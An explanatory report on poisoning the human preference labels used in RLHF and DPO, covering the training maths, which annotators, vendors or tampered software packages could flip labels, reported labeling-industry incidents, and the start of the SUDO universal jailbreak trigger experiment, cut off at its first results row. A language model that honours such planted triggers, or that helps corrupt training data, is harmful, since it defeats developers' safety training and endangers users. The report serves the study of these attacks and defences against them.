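# Poisoned preference labels: how corrupt annotators and labeling vendors could change a language model

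## How human comparisons train a model, and what a corrupt annotator can change

Preference poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the human judgments that developers use to train language models. For each judgment, a person reads a prompt and two answers and marks one answer as better. The developer then adjusts the model to make answers of the preferred kind more likely. Developers often find annotators, the people paid to judge, rank or write answers, through a labeling vendor, which recruits them and sells their labels. Anyone who controls some of the labels can try to make the model behave in ways the developer did not choose.

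### Collecting the comparisons

A language model is first trained to predict text, and at that point it may continue a question instead of answering it. Developers turn it into an assistant through further training, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides into three stages: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers; training on preferences; and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check, such as math problems. Human comparisons are used in the preference stage, where the best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

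*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard recipe, which OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a labeling vendor. The contractors wrote example answers, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about 13,000 prompts trained the model to imitate them. Contractors also ranked the model's own answers to 33,000 prompts, and these rankings were used to train a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a numerical score. In the last stage, the language model, which researchers call the policy during this stage, was trained on 31,000 prompts and received a score for each answer. The reward model gave these scores in place of human annotators, so any corruption in it would have affected every answer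 it scored.

The data consists of comparisons, each with a prompt, two answers, and a label marking the preferred one. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine answers at a time, then split each ranking into all its possible pairs, giving six comparisons for four answers and 36 for nine. One dishonest ranking could therefore produce up to 36 corrupt comparisons.

For an early assistant, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic instead asked crowdworkers to hold conversations with a model. At each turn the worker wrote a message and chose between two replies, and the conversation continued from the chosen reply. Workers also recorded how strong each preference was. The researchers dropped the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. Roughly 20 workers supplied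 about 80 percent of the data, an average of 4 percent each.

Language models now supply many such labels. Lambert estimates that one human comparison in 2026 costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, while a model's judgment costs less than a cent. Laboratories still treat human data as a competitive advantage, and the mix of human and model labels behind current models is not public. This limits what anyone can infer from a count of corrupt labels, because a thousand of them have less influence in a dataset labeled mostly by models.

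### From labels to scores

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a gap of 1 gives 73 percent and a gap of 2 gives 88 percent. Only the gap matters, so adding the same number to every score changes nothing. To fit the scores, the developer adjusts the reward model until it makes the observed labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing this loss, summed over all comparisons:

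loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose 100 people label the same pair and 80 of them prefer A. Let d be the gap r(A) − r(B) between the reward model's scores. The total loss is −80 log sigmoid(d) − 20 log sigmoid(−d), which is smallest when sigmoid(d) = 0.8, so d = ln(80/20) = 1.39. If an attacker reverses ten of the labels that favored A, the count becomes 70 to 30 and the fitted gap shrinks to ln(70/30) = 0.85. Thirty reversals make the count 50 to 50 and the gap zero. With forty, the gap is −0.41, and the reward model scores B above A.

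In real datasets, most pairs receive only one label or a few. If a single label for A were all the model had to fit, it could always lower the loss further by widening the gap between the two answers' scores. But the same network has to score every answer in the dataset, so a label on one pair also changes the scores of similar answers. A corrupt annotator can therefore influence the model by supplying most of the labels that bear on some pattern, such as a topic, a style or an odd word in the prompt, without outvoting colleagues on any particular pair.

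Bai and colleagues tested whether the gap between two answers' scores predicts how often people prefer the higher-scoring one, as the formula requires. A reward model trained only on helpfulness labels was very well calibrated, while models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness labels were slightly underconfident. A well-calibrated model's scores faithfully reproduce the annotators' choices, including any dishonest ones.

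### From scores to answers

Most poisoning experiments on RLHF train the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and PPO changes the policy a little so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Because the reward model is only an approximation of human judgment, the developer subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

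training signal = r(answer) − β × log(π(answer) / π_start(answer))

π(answer) is the probability that the policy writes the answer, π_start(answer) is the probability that the starting model (normally the one that SFT produced) writes it, and β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for drifting from the starting model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The penalty keeps the policy writing the kinds of answers that the reward model scores accurately, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring reply.

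In the ideal solution, each answer's starting probability is multiplied by e^(r/β), and the results are rescaled to sum to one. If the starting model in the example writes A and B equally often and β is 0.1, the honest gap of 1.39 makes A about a million times as likely as B. Ten reversed labels lower that ratio to about 4,800, a change that no user would notice. Thirty make the two answers equally likely, and forty make B 58 times as likely as A. Actual PPO runs only approximate this solution, but the arithmetic suggests that poison could do little visible harm up to some amount and a great deal soon after.

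A poisoned reward model does not guarantee a poisoned policy, because PPO can reinforce a bad answer only if the policy writes it. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, point out that a corrupt annotator neither chooses nor labels the answers at this stage. Their attack assumes that the developer reuses the annotators' prompts during PPO, as Anthropic's recipe suggested.

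A developer can also use a reward model without further training the language model. In best-of-N selection, the language model writes N answers to a prompt and the system returns the one the reward model scores highest. Bai and colleagues collected part of their data this way, mostly with N = 16, and called the procedure rejection sampling. Lambert uses that name only for a variant that then fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring answers. Under best-of-N, a corrupt reward model immediately affects which answers are returned, but it can only select from answers the language model already writes.

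Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, removes the separate reward model. They rearranged the ideal solution so that an answer's score follows from how much more probable the policy makes it than the starting model did. Putting that score into the Bradley-Terry loss gives:

loss = −log sigmoid(β log[π(chosen) / π_start(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected) / π_start(rejected)])

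Each DPO training step makes the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less probable, and the step is larger when the policy's current ranking of the pair disagrees with the label. This weighting can help an attacker, because reversing the label on a pair that the policy already ranks correctly produces a large update in the wrong direction. DPO also trains the policy on the answers in the dataset, so an answer that an attacker wrote affects the policy directly and not only through a score.

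### What an attacker can change

Studies of preference poisoning assume quite different amounts of attacker control, so their results are hard to compare unless that assumption is clear. The weakest attacker can only flip labels, reversing which of two answers counts as preferred without changing the prompt or either answer. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) study this case in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* because the developer usually fixes the options before any annotator sees them. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) stresses that such an attacker has to work with whatever pairs the dataset already contains.

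An annotator in Anthropic's setup had more power because the same person wrote the prompt and judged the replies. They can raise any subject and put any word into the prompt, but the model still writes both replies. If both are harmless, the annotator has no harmful one to reward. A developer could remove this power by giving the two tasks to different people, but Lambert notes that this is hardly practical for long conversations, in which each new message has to follow the reply just chosen.

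The strongest attacker can inject comparisons, adding whole records and choosing the prompt, both answers and the label. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) regard injection as a strong assumption and call the annotator who can only flip labels arguably the most realistic threat. That is fair where annotators only judge answers, but it understates what Anthropic's crowdworkers could do. Injection can take more votes than flipping. In the 80-to-20 example, thirty flips produce a tie, while an attacker who can only add votes for B needs sixty, because each flip also removes a vote from A.

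People in certain positions in the labeling trade have these powers. Wu and colleagues mention that an attacker could use fake accounts, install malware on a user's device, bribe regular annotators, or get in through an outsourcing firm. An attacker could also corrupt a published dataset, because developers would rather reuse a public collection than gather a new one, as Rafailov and colleagues observe.

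| Position | Records within reach | Likely power |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator | That person's share of the work | Label flips, plus prompts where the task includes writing them |
| Several annotators in collusion | Their combined share | The same, and they can confirm one another's labels on shared pairs |
| Hijacked account | The account's work until someone notices | The same as the account's owner |
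| Labeling vendor | Everything the vendor delivers | Label flips, and injection unless the developer checks records against its own logs |
| Labeling software | Every label that passes through it | Label flips after an honest annotator has chosen, possibly changes to the text |
| Public dataset | The whole collection, for every developer who downloads it | Injection |

Ordinary users also belong on the list when a developer trains on the choices they make in a chat product. Rando and Tramèr single out this practice as likely to make data quality harder to control.

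What an attacker can do also depends on what they know. Wu and colleagues distinguish attackers who see the whole dataset and know the reward model's design from attackers who lack one or both. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) makes a related distinction between training on a fixed dataset and training on labels that arrive from annotators in real time. An intruder with a finished dataset can search it for the most damaging labels to flip, while an annotator labeling in real time must decide on each pair as it appears, without seeing the other annotators' labels.

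### Hidden triggers and open shifts

An attacker may want bad behavior to stay hidden until someone activates it, usually with a trigger, which is a word or phrase in the prompt. A universal jailbreak trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests on any topic. In Rando and Tramèr's formulation, the attacker wants the reward model to score the harmful answer above the harmless one only when the trigger is present. The attacker also wants the model to behave normally on ordinary prompts, since misbehavior there could prompt an investigation.

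The other aim is to change the model's behavior for every user, for example by making it favor one company's product or one side of a dispute. Wu and colleagues describe attacks that promote or demote a target. Their examples of demotion include a firm that wants a competitor's product to look worse, and someone who wants a chatbot to withhold vaccine information from people who ask about an infectious disease. They measure the success of a promotion by how often the target scores at least as high as randomly drawn alternatives.

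Honest annotators never type a secret trigger, so the attacker supplies all the labels on prompts that contain it, however small a part of the dataset those prompts are. An attacker who wants to shift the model's behavior on ordinary prompts competes with honest labels on the same subjects, as in the 80-to-20 example, unless few others label the subject. But a trigger has two drawbacks. The reward model must learn that one word reverses a rule that holds everywhere else, and the attacker must be able to write prompts. Someone who can only flip labels would have to use a word or topic already in the prompts.

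### Malice, error and disagreement

Most wrong or surprising labels have innocent causes. If 20 of the 100 annotators click at random, the expected count is 74 to 26, and the gap falls from 1.39 to 1.05. If the same 20 conspire to vote for B, the expected count is 64 to 36, and the gap falls to 0.58. With 40 careless annotators, the gap is still 0.75 in A's favor, whereas 40 conspirators reverse the preference. On average, random clicking weakens the preference in the honest labels but cannot reverse it.

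Honest annotators can also make errors that consistently favor one kind of answer. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that lying is not helpful, yet the workers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work, evidently without trying them. A model trained on such labels learns to invent links, just as it would if a hostile annotator had supplied them. The training data contain the annotator's choice but not the motive, so motive matters mainly for predicting what an annotator will do next or deciding whether to dismiss one.

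Sincere disagreement is even more common. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors, who had passed a screening test and worked from detailed instructions, agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. Bai and colleagues selected crowdworkers by spot-checking their writing rather than by the quality of their labels, and these workers agreed with Anthropic's own researchers about 63 percent of the time. If an annotator who normally agrees with a colleague 73 percent of the time starts flipping a random tenth of their labels, agreement drops only to about 68 percent, a smaller difference than the one between these two projects.

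Poisoned preference labels are hard to detect because there is no ground truth to check them against. In mathematics or spelling, a checker can look up the right answer and count an annotator's mistakes. A preference label records only that somebody liked one answer better. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the alternative, and sometimes both are wrong. Wu and colleagues conclude that even manual screening cannot reliably pick out poisoned labels, because each could be an unusual but sincere opinion. Their argument is strongest for matters of taste and weaker where one answer is plainly false or dangerous. Even then, harmful text in a dataset is weak evidence of poisoning, because it may have been collected deliberately. Bai and colleagues asked some workers to provoke the model and select the more harmful reply, so that training could teach it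 to avoid such replies.

### Measuring an attack

Researchers describe the size of an attack by its poison rate, the share of a training dataset that the attacker has corrupted. The rate depends on what counts as the dataset. Rando and Tramèr measured theirs against only the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data, where 0.5 percent meant 212 comparisons. The same 212 would be roughly 0.25 percent of the harmlessness and helpfulness parts combined, which contain about 86,000 comparisons. The number of people needed to reach a given rate also varies. One prolific worker at Anthropic could have supplied several percent of the labels, while on a platform with thousands of occasional workers, many would have to collude to corrupt the same share.

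The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attacker's intended behavior appears. For a reward model, this may be how often the target answer outscores an alternative, and for a policy, how often the model gives the target answer. Rando and Tramèr instead measure how often their reward model scores the safe answer higher when the trigger is present. In their results, a lower number therefore means a stronger attack, and anything below 50 percent means that the model scores the harmful answer higher more often than not. To judge the policy, they score its answers with an unpoisoned reward model, after removing the trigger from the prompts.

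An attack's stealth is usually measured by the reward model's accuracy on clean data, which is the share of honest, trigger-free test comparisons in which the model gives the human choice the higher score. If this accuracy holds steady, a developer's routine tests will show nothing wrong. Wu and colleagues argue that even a loss of more than ten percentage points need not discredit a dataset, since people disagree so much about preferences. That seems to overstate how large a loss would go unnoticed. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted the choices of annotators from the groups in their training data with 72.4 percent accuracy, and those of annotators from a group outside the training data with 69.6 percent, each with a margin of error below one point. A developer with a baseline that steady would notice a ten-point fall, though probably not a fall of two or three.

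## How preference labels are bought, and what has gone wrong in practice

The number of labels one corrupt person can reach depends partly on how the developer bought them. The large AI developers all buy from several vendors at once, according to *Feeding the machine*, a feature The Verge published in December 2025. The article cites estimates by investors and industry insiders that developers were spending more than $10 billion on training data that year, with about five companies paying most of it. The figure is rough and includes spending on example answers, grading criteria and practice software as well as comparisons.

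### The main vendors

Scale AI and Surge AI became the two largest suppliers of the human ratings used to train chatbots. Scale built its workforce through easy online sign-up. Its Outlier platform has 900,000 workers, according to Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you’re working on?* (2026), a report on a privacy complaint about how Outlier tracks them. Surge recruited more selectively and paid better.

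Newer vendors specialize in professionals. Malone's *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (2026) reports pay of $100 an hour or more, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes advertisements offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour. Mercor, one of the largest of these vendors, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day (about $130 each), according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026).

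| Vendor | How it finds and organizes annotators |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | Open sign-up on platforms it owns, chiefly Remotasks and Outlier |
| Surge AI | A smaller platform, Data Annotation Tech, with tighter quality controls and pay of around $30 an hour |
| Mercor | A language model interviews professionals, who then join projects for outside clients |
| Handshake AI | Recruits from the 20 million students and graduates on its parent company's job site |
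| Turing | A former staffing agency that moved into training data after OpenAI approached it in 2022 |
| Labelbox | Sells labeling software and also supplies annotators, whom an AI interviewer screens |
| Invisible Technologies | Once a remote-assistant service; about 30 percent of its annotators hold a master's degree or doctorate |

Paying annotators more may get better judgment, but it also makes a second opinion expensive. In a narrow specialty, few people may be qualified to give one.

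A vendor's owners can be a concern too. In June 2025 Meta bought 49 percent of Scale and hired its chief executive, and rival developers began to leave because they doubted they could still trust the data. OpenAI was phasing out its work with Scale that month, although Scale had met only a small fraction of OpenAI's needs (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*). In September Scale's interim chief executive still listed OpenAI as a client, along with Google, Microsoft and xAI. *Feeding the machine* reports no tampering, but a company that part-owns its competitors' supplier has a motive to let their labels get worse.

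The same vendors also sell to laboratories in rival countries. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites Forbes as reporting that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American labeling firms. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 to attract more clients there, including Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

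### From the developer to the annotator and back

The developer first writes instructions for the annotators and usually has a model produce the two answers they will compare. Someone who tampered with the instructions could bias every label that followed, for instance by telling annotators to treat any refusal as unhelpful. But hundreds of people may read the instructions, so someone would probably object to a crude change.

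The next step depends on whose software shows the comparison to the annotator. Some developers run their own. Sacra's *Surge AI Enables Internal Recruitment*, a note from an investment research firm, describes teams that load prompts and answers into labeling tools and send the tasks to their own annotators. Mercor (2026) says that many of its customers work on their own platforms. When the developer runs the software, each choice can go straight into the developer's records, and a corrupt vendor can influence the labels only through the people it supplies.

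If the vendor runs the labeling software, the developer may receive only a finished file. The developer can check the prompts and answers in that file against its own copies, but it has no independent record of what each annotator clicked. That check would therefore not detect labels that a vendor's employee flipped before delivery.

There may be more companies between the vendor and the annotator. In 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a writer under the pseudonym Katya describes how an advertisement from a recruiting firm, Crossing Hurdles, led her to Mercor, where an AI system interviewed her. To take the job, she had to sign a contract, accept a background check and install monitoring software. She joined several hundred people who were writing questions for a chatbot, ideal answers to them, and lists of what made each answer ideal. Each task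 took hours, and the results then went to reviewers.

Managers referred to the buyer only as "the client" and never told Katya what the project was for. This secrecy hinders an attacker who wants to corrupt a particular company's model, though an annotator may be able to guess the client from the tasks. It also makes honest annotators less useful as witnesses, because they cannot easily tell when an instruction is out of place if they don't know the project's purpose. Mercor paused the project two days after she started and soon cancelled it, and such short jobs leave little time to notice a pattern in anyone's choices.

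Where reviewers can overrule annotators, a corrupt reviewer can reach more labels than a corrupt annotator, because each reviewer handles many people's work. The annotators would not notice unless someone told them what happened to their submissions. According to Sacra's *Surge Displacing Scale in RLHF*, Surge's system lets clients track agreement among annotators and automatically reassigns weak work. For comparisons, Sacra's warning that one bad judgment can poison a training set is an exaggeration, because flipping one label in the earlier example of 80 votes against 20 moves the fitted gap only from 1.39 to 1.32.

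### Spam and chatbot-written work

The best-documented failure on a large platform involved contributors who wanted to be paid without doing the work. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarizes internal documents that Inc. magazine obtained about Bulba Experts, a Scale program that helped train Google's AI systems. The program was meant to employ specialists, but between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded it with what the documents call spam, including gibberish, false information and chatbot-written reasoning.

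A former manager who reviewed contributors' work told Inc. that the client required certain degrees, but nobody checked that contributors had them. The manager also recalled that colleagues once assigned 800 spammers to the team. Some contributors Scale had caught came back by using a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location. Scale disputes the story and says its safeguards removed spam before anything reached customers. If so, Google's models were never trained on the spam, but the public evidence doesn't settle whether Scale is right.

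The work in this case was worthless from the start, rather than honest labels that someone altered later, and the motive was money. The episode is still relevant to poisoning, because a person who can submit nonsense for months could instead submit carefully chosen labels, which would look much more like honest work.

Scale's supervisors were also advised to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a program that estimates whether a chatbot wrote a text. Landymore gives no figure for how much of the work came from chatbots. Such a detector is of little use for comparisons, because an annotator who asks a chatbot which answer is better and then picks that answer submits no text to examine.

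Chatbot labels can also do more damage than random clicking. Careless people choose differently from one another, so their errors partly cancel. If 20 of 100 annotators ask the same chatbot about the same pair, they will mostly get the same answer. If the chatbot prefers B where 80 percent of honest people prefer A, those 20 annotators have the same effect as the 20 conspirators described earlier, although none of them intends any harm.

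### Accounts for sale

Vendors pay less in poor countries than in rich ones, so accounts registered in Europe or North America have resale value. For *Scams and Shadow Workers*, AlgorithmWatch reporters went undercover in Facebook and WhatsApp groups where people trade these accounts. A man with a Kenyan phone number offered to open an Outlier account in the name of a supposed resident of Spain. He used a residential proxy, which makes a connection appear to come from a household in another country. He claimed to prepare ten false accounts a day. The reporters stopped when Outlier asked for a photo of an identity document, so they did not establish whether the account would have passed the identity check.

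The reporters also tried to buy an account. The seller took $100, kept demanding more and never handed over the account, so some of this market is fraud against buyers. Rentals look more genuine. When the reporters advertised an account and offered 40 percent of its earnings to whoever did the work, six people in Kenya replied. One reported getting 50 percent from an account owner in Canada, and another sent images as proof of having worked through an Italian account.

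Business Insider's *AI training is booming* counted at least 100 Facebook groups that sold access to real and fake annotator accounts. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the reporters asked about them. Outlier's spokesperson told AlgorithmWatch that the company requires every contributor to pass identity verification and investigates suspicious accounts, but did not say whether Outlier can be certain who is doing the work.

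Neither investigation found anyone altering labels for a purpose. People who rent accounts have a reason to label well, since poor work gets an account suspended. The danger is that one person can hold many accounts. A man who claimed to lead a team of annotators in Kenya complained to AlgorithmWatch that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. On a project with 400 accounts doing equal work, 40 would supply a tenth of the labels. If several of them received the same pair, their owner could also make their labels agree, and the developer would take that agreement as a sign of quality.

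### Leaked files and the Mercor breach

Vendors have struggled to keep their clients' documents private. In June 2025 journalists found confidential Scale files about work for Meta, Google and xAI open to outsiders. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* quotes Scale as saying it had since disabled public sharing. Two Surge documents leaked a month later. According to the Wikipedia article *Surge AI*, one contained safety guidelines for training models and the other listed websites that contractors working on Anthropic's models could and could not use. Bloomberg Government's *Scale AI Sues Rival Startup Mercor, Alleging Secrets Theft* (2025) reports that Scale sued Mercor in September, alleging that a former Scale employee had taken more than 100 documents while in contact with Mercor.

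These cases involved people seeing or copying files, not changing labels. An attacker could still use the guidelines in such files to learn what reviewers expect an honest label to look like.

The most serious known breach of a vendor hit Mercor in March 2026. A hacking group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free library that programmers use to connect applications to AI services. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that LiteLLM is typically downloaded millions of times a day and that the code, which harvested login credentials, was discovered and removed within hours. Mercor confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected. The extortion gang Lapsus$ then claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data and published samples.

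Meta paused its work with Mercor, a company spokesman confirmed in a report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. OpenAI and Anthropic opened their own investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

Mercor published its findings in June, after working with Google's security firm Mandiant and others. It found that the attackers had reached sensitive information about "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million registered experts. It said the effect on customer information was very limited because many customers use their own platforms. The blogger ajing (2026), who worked from published reports rather than the stolen files, describes a much larger loss. According to ajing, the hackers claimed to have 84 workspaces from Airtable, an online database service, with grading criteria and preference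 labels made for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers. That claim remains unconfirmed.

Nolan's report describes theft and mentions no altered labels. But stolen credentials sometimes let an intruder change records as well as copy them. An intruder with the same kind of access might have been able to flip labels in a database that Mercor hosted, and would have had no reason to announce it.

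### Software that flips its users' labels

The malicious code in LiteLLM targeted passwords. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) examines what such code could do inside the software that trains the model. Developers can download free training packages, and the most popular, TRL, had more than eight million downloads by January 2025. In the paper's scenario, an attacker publishes a package, or tampers with an existing one, and adds a classifier that recognizes comparisons on a chosen subject. If a user's data contains such comparisons, the package flips some or all of their labels before training begins. It handles other data normally, so most users would see nothing unusual.

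The user in the experiment wants a model that avoids hate speech. Entezami and Naseh took 6,192 comparisons from Anthropic's public dataset, and their classifier marked 25 percent of them, about 1,550, as containing hate speech. They flipped the labels on between a quarter and all of the marked comparisons. They trained two kinds of reward model on the resulting data, starting from small, older language models, DistilBERT and the smallest GPT-2, and tested them on comparisons with unflipped labels.

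| Flipped share of marked comparisons | Share of the whole dataset | Accuracy, DistilBERT | Accuracy, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 65.7% | 66.7% |
| 25% | 6.25% | 63.7% | 65.6% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 62.7% | 66.0% |
| 75% | 18.75% | 59.9% | 63.0% |
| 100% | 25% | 59.1% | 63.4% |

Even when the package reversed every marked label, accuracy fell by only 3.3 points for GPT-2 and 6.7 for DistilBERT. Most of the test comparisons probably had nothing to do with hate speech, so the overall figure hides much of the damage on the targeted subject.

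Entezami and Naseh also compared the scores that the honest and corrupted reward models gave to a separate set of texts, many of them about the targeted groups. The corrupted models generally gave higher scores, and the researchers infer that these models would encourage hate speech. That inference is weak because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change which texts a reward model prefers.

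The next test gives better evidence. The researchers used PPO to train three sizes of GPT-2, from 117 million to 762 million parameters, against each reward model, and scored all the answers with the same honest reward model. Scores tended to fall after training against a corrupted model, most consistently when all the marked labels had been reversed, though reversing a quarter of them was enough to change the scores noticeably. The largest model's scores instead moved toward zero, which the researchers read as a drop in quality. The study shows that the package can defeat the user's aim in very small models. It doesn't show how hateful those models became, because the researchers did not have people judge the answers and reported shifts in score instead of a rate of hateful replies.

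Unlike a corrupt annotator, a supplier of this kind can use its package to alter labels after honest people have produced them, so screening those people would not help. It can also reach poison rates of 6 to 25 percent without recruiting or bribing anyone. A developer who had trained every earlier reward model with the same package would have no uncorrupted baseline for comparison. The package could also flip the test labels, making a corrupted model appear accurate. The developer could still catch the tampering by comparing the labels that go into training with a copy stored elsewhere.

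### Why poisoning could go unreported

None of these incidents is a confirmed case of deliberate preference poisoning in a deployed model. The spammers wanted pay, the account sellers wanted a share of other people's pay, and Lapsus$ makes its money from extortion. This is somewhat reassuring because people who gain access to labeling systems seem to have easier ways to profit than changing how a chatbot responds. A competitor or an attacker with a political aim would weigh the options differently.

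A lack of reported cases would still be weak evidence that nobody has tried to poison preference labels. Extortionists publicize a theft to get a ransom, but poisoning works only if the developer does not find out. A flipped label looks like an honest disagreement, and behavior that depends on a secret trigger may never appear in ordinary use.

Even a developer or vendor that suspected poisoning might not disclose it, because developers guard the details of their training and vendors can lose clients quickly after bad news. Poisoning would also be hard to investigate. Mercor's security team could look for signs of an intrusion, but would find none if a contractor had used a legitimate account to enter dishonest preferences.

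### How much training still depends on bought comparisons

Developers keep the mix of human and model labels secret, so outsiders have to judge it from what developers buy. In late 2025 Surge's chief executive, Edwin Chen, told The Verge that demand for the older kinds of data was still rising, along with demand for the new ones. He sells such data, but other evidence supports his claim. Hornstein and Weinberg, in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, describe lawyers, doctors and PhD holders who grade models' answers. They put Handshake's revenue from AI training at nearly $1 billion a year, up from a pace of about $150 million in November 2025. After Mercor cancelled Katya's first project, it soon offered her another, rating a chatbot's conversations with real users on tone and on how well the chatbot followed instructions.

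Even so, the human share of the labels may be shrinking. Interconnects' *Futures of the data foundry business model* (2024) observed that RLHF was growing while people played a smaller part in it, because language models were producing more of the data. If both trends have continued, developers now buy more human judgments than before, but most of their data is machine-made. The machine-made data would dilute an attacker's labels, unless the models that produced it had learned from those labels.

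When a language model judges comparisons, outside annotators don't label them, but they still influence the labels because the judge has usually learned from earlier human choices. Reboot's *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, an essay by someone who trains such models, makes the same point about machine-made data in general, which still derives from human work. A judge with a corrupted preference would apply it to every pair it judges on the affected subject, far more often than any annotator could. But a developer can test a judge as often as it likes, and replace it.

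Some developers give the judge model a written constitution, a list of principles for choosing between answers. Labeling vendors and their annotators don't choose these principles and cannot edit them, and the list is short enough for many of the developer's employees to read. The remaining weak point is the judge model itself, because it may have learned from bought data what words such as "harmful" or "fair" mean in practice.

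Automatically checkable rewards reduce the exposure further, but only for some tasks. When a program tests whether code runs or a sum is right, the score doesn't depend on anyone's taste. People still write the problems and the tests, and vendors sell both. Vendors also sell reinforcement learning environments, which are simplified copies of real software where a model practices tasks. Dina (2026) reports in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor bought Deeptune, a startup that trains AI systems, in July 2026. A corrupt supplier could write a test that rewards bad work, but a developer can run the test and examine it. No program can check whether an answer favors one company's product or treats a political dispute fairly, and those are the preferences some attackers would most like to shift.

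When a task has no clear right answer, developers increasingly order rubrics, which are lists of criteria for scoring answers to a particular prompt. A rubric that OpenAI released for a question about an unresponsive neighbor has 19 criteria, including whether the answer advises checking for a pulse. *Feeding the machine* reports that developers order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for a single training run, and that an expert may spend ten hours or more on one. At $100 an hour, such a rubric costs at least $1,000 in labor, while Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs a dollar or more.

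Each rubric therefore deserves more protection than a single label, because it scores every answer the model tries for that prompt during training, while a label only records a choice between two existing answers. Suppose a corrupt expert adds a twentieth criterion to 19 honest ones, rewarding any answer that mentions a certain brand of defibrillator. It is worth only a twentieth of the total, but if two of the model's attempts meet the honest criteria equally well and only one mentions the brand, training reinforces that one. In a narrow field, one expert might also write a large part of all the rubrics. A poisoned criterion is easier to check than a poisoned label, however, because a second expert can read and dispute a written sentence, whereas a preference label may be only a click.

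## The first experiments on implanting a universal jailbreak trigger

No public incident shows what dishonest preference labels would do to a model, so the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers corrupt a dataset themselves. In 2023, Rando and Tramèr, at ETH Zurich, conducted the founding study, which tested whether an annotator could use RLHF to plant a universal jailbreak trigger. They published it in 2024 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. Its models are small and old by the standards of 2026, but researchers still reuse its design. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors in Large Language Model Alignment* (Baumann, 2024) applied the attack to DPO and three other training methods, and Rando and Tramèr later organized a contest to find triggers hidden in poisoned models.

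*A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) calls this the first poisoning attack to exploit RLHF. That slightly overstates its novelty, because BadGPT, an attack published earlier in 2023 and covered in the same survey, had already taught a reward model to give high scores to the wrong sentiment when a trigger appeared. Rando and Tramèr's goal was broader than BadGPT's single narrow task, because they wanted their trigger to work even on subjects absent from the attacker's poisoned data.

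### The attack and its simulation

On a project like Anthropic's, a corrupt annotator writes a harmful request, adds a secret word at the end, and marks the more harmful of the two replies as better. In most of the experiments, the word was SUDO, after a Unix command that lets a user act with an administrator's powers.

Rando and Tramèr simulated a corrupt annotator by altering the harmlessness part of Anthropic's public dataset. They picked comparisons at random, appended the trigger SUDO to the prompts and swapped the preference labels. They left the answers unchanged, so the simulated attacker controlled the trigger and the labels but could not write a harmful answer and mark it as preferred.

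They then ran the whole training process on the 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of LLaMA-2, a family of open models from Meta. In the SFT stage, they trained the models to imitate the preferred answers from both the helpfulness and the harmlessness data, including the poisoned ones. They built the reward model by adding a layer to the SFT model so that it outputs a single number, then training it on the harmlessness comparisons alone. Finally, they used PPO to train the policy on the prompts from those comparisons, so at a poison rate of 5 percent, 5 percent of the PPO prompts also ended in SUDO.

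### Results for the reward model

The researchers tested each reward model on about 2,200 comparisons that it had not seen in training, once as written and once with SUDO added to every prompt. Accuracy is how often the model scored the safe answer higher, so low accuracy on triggered prompts means the attack worked.

| Poison rate | Poisoned comparisons (approx.) | 7B, clean | 7B, triggered | 13B, clean | 13B, triggered |
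|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
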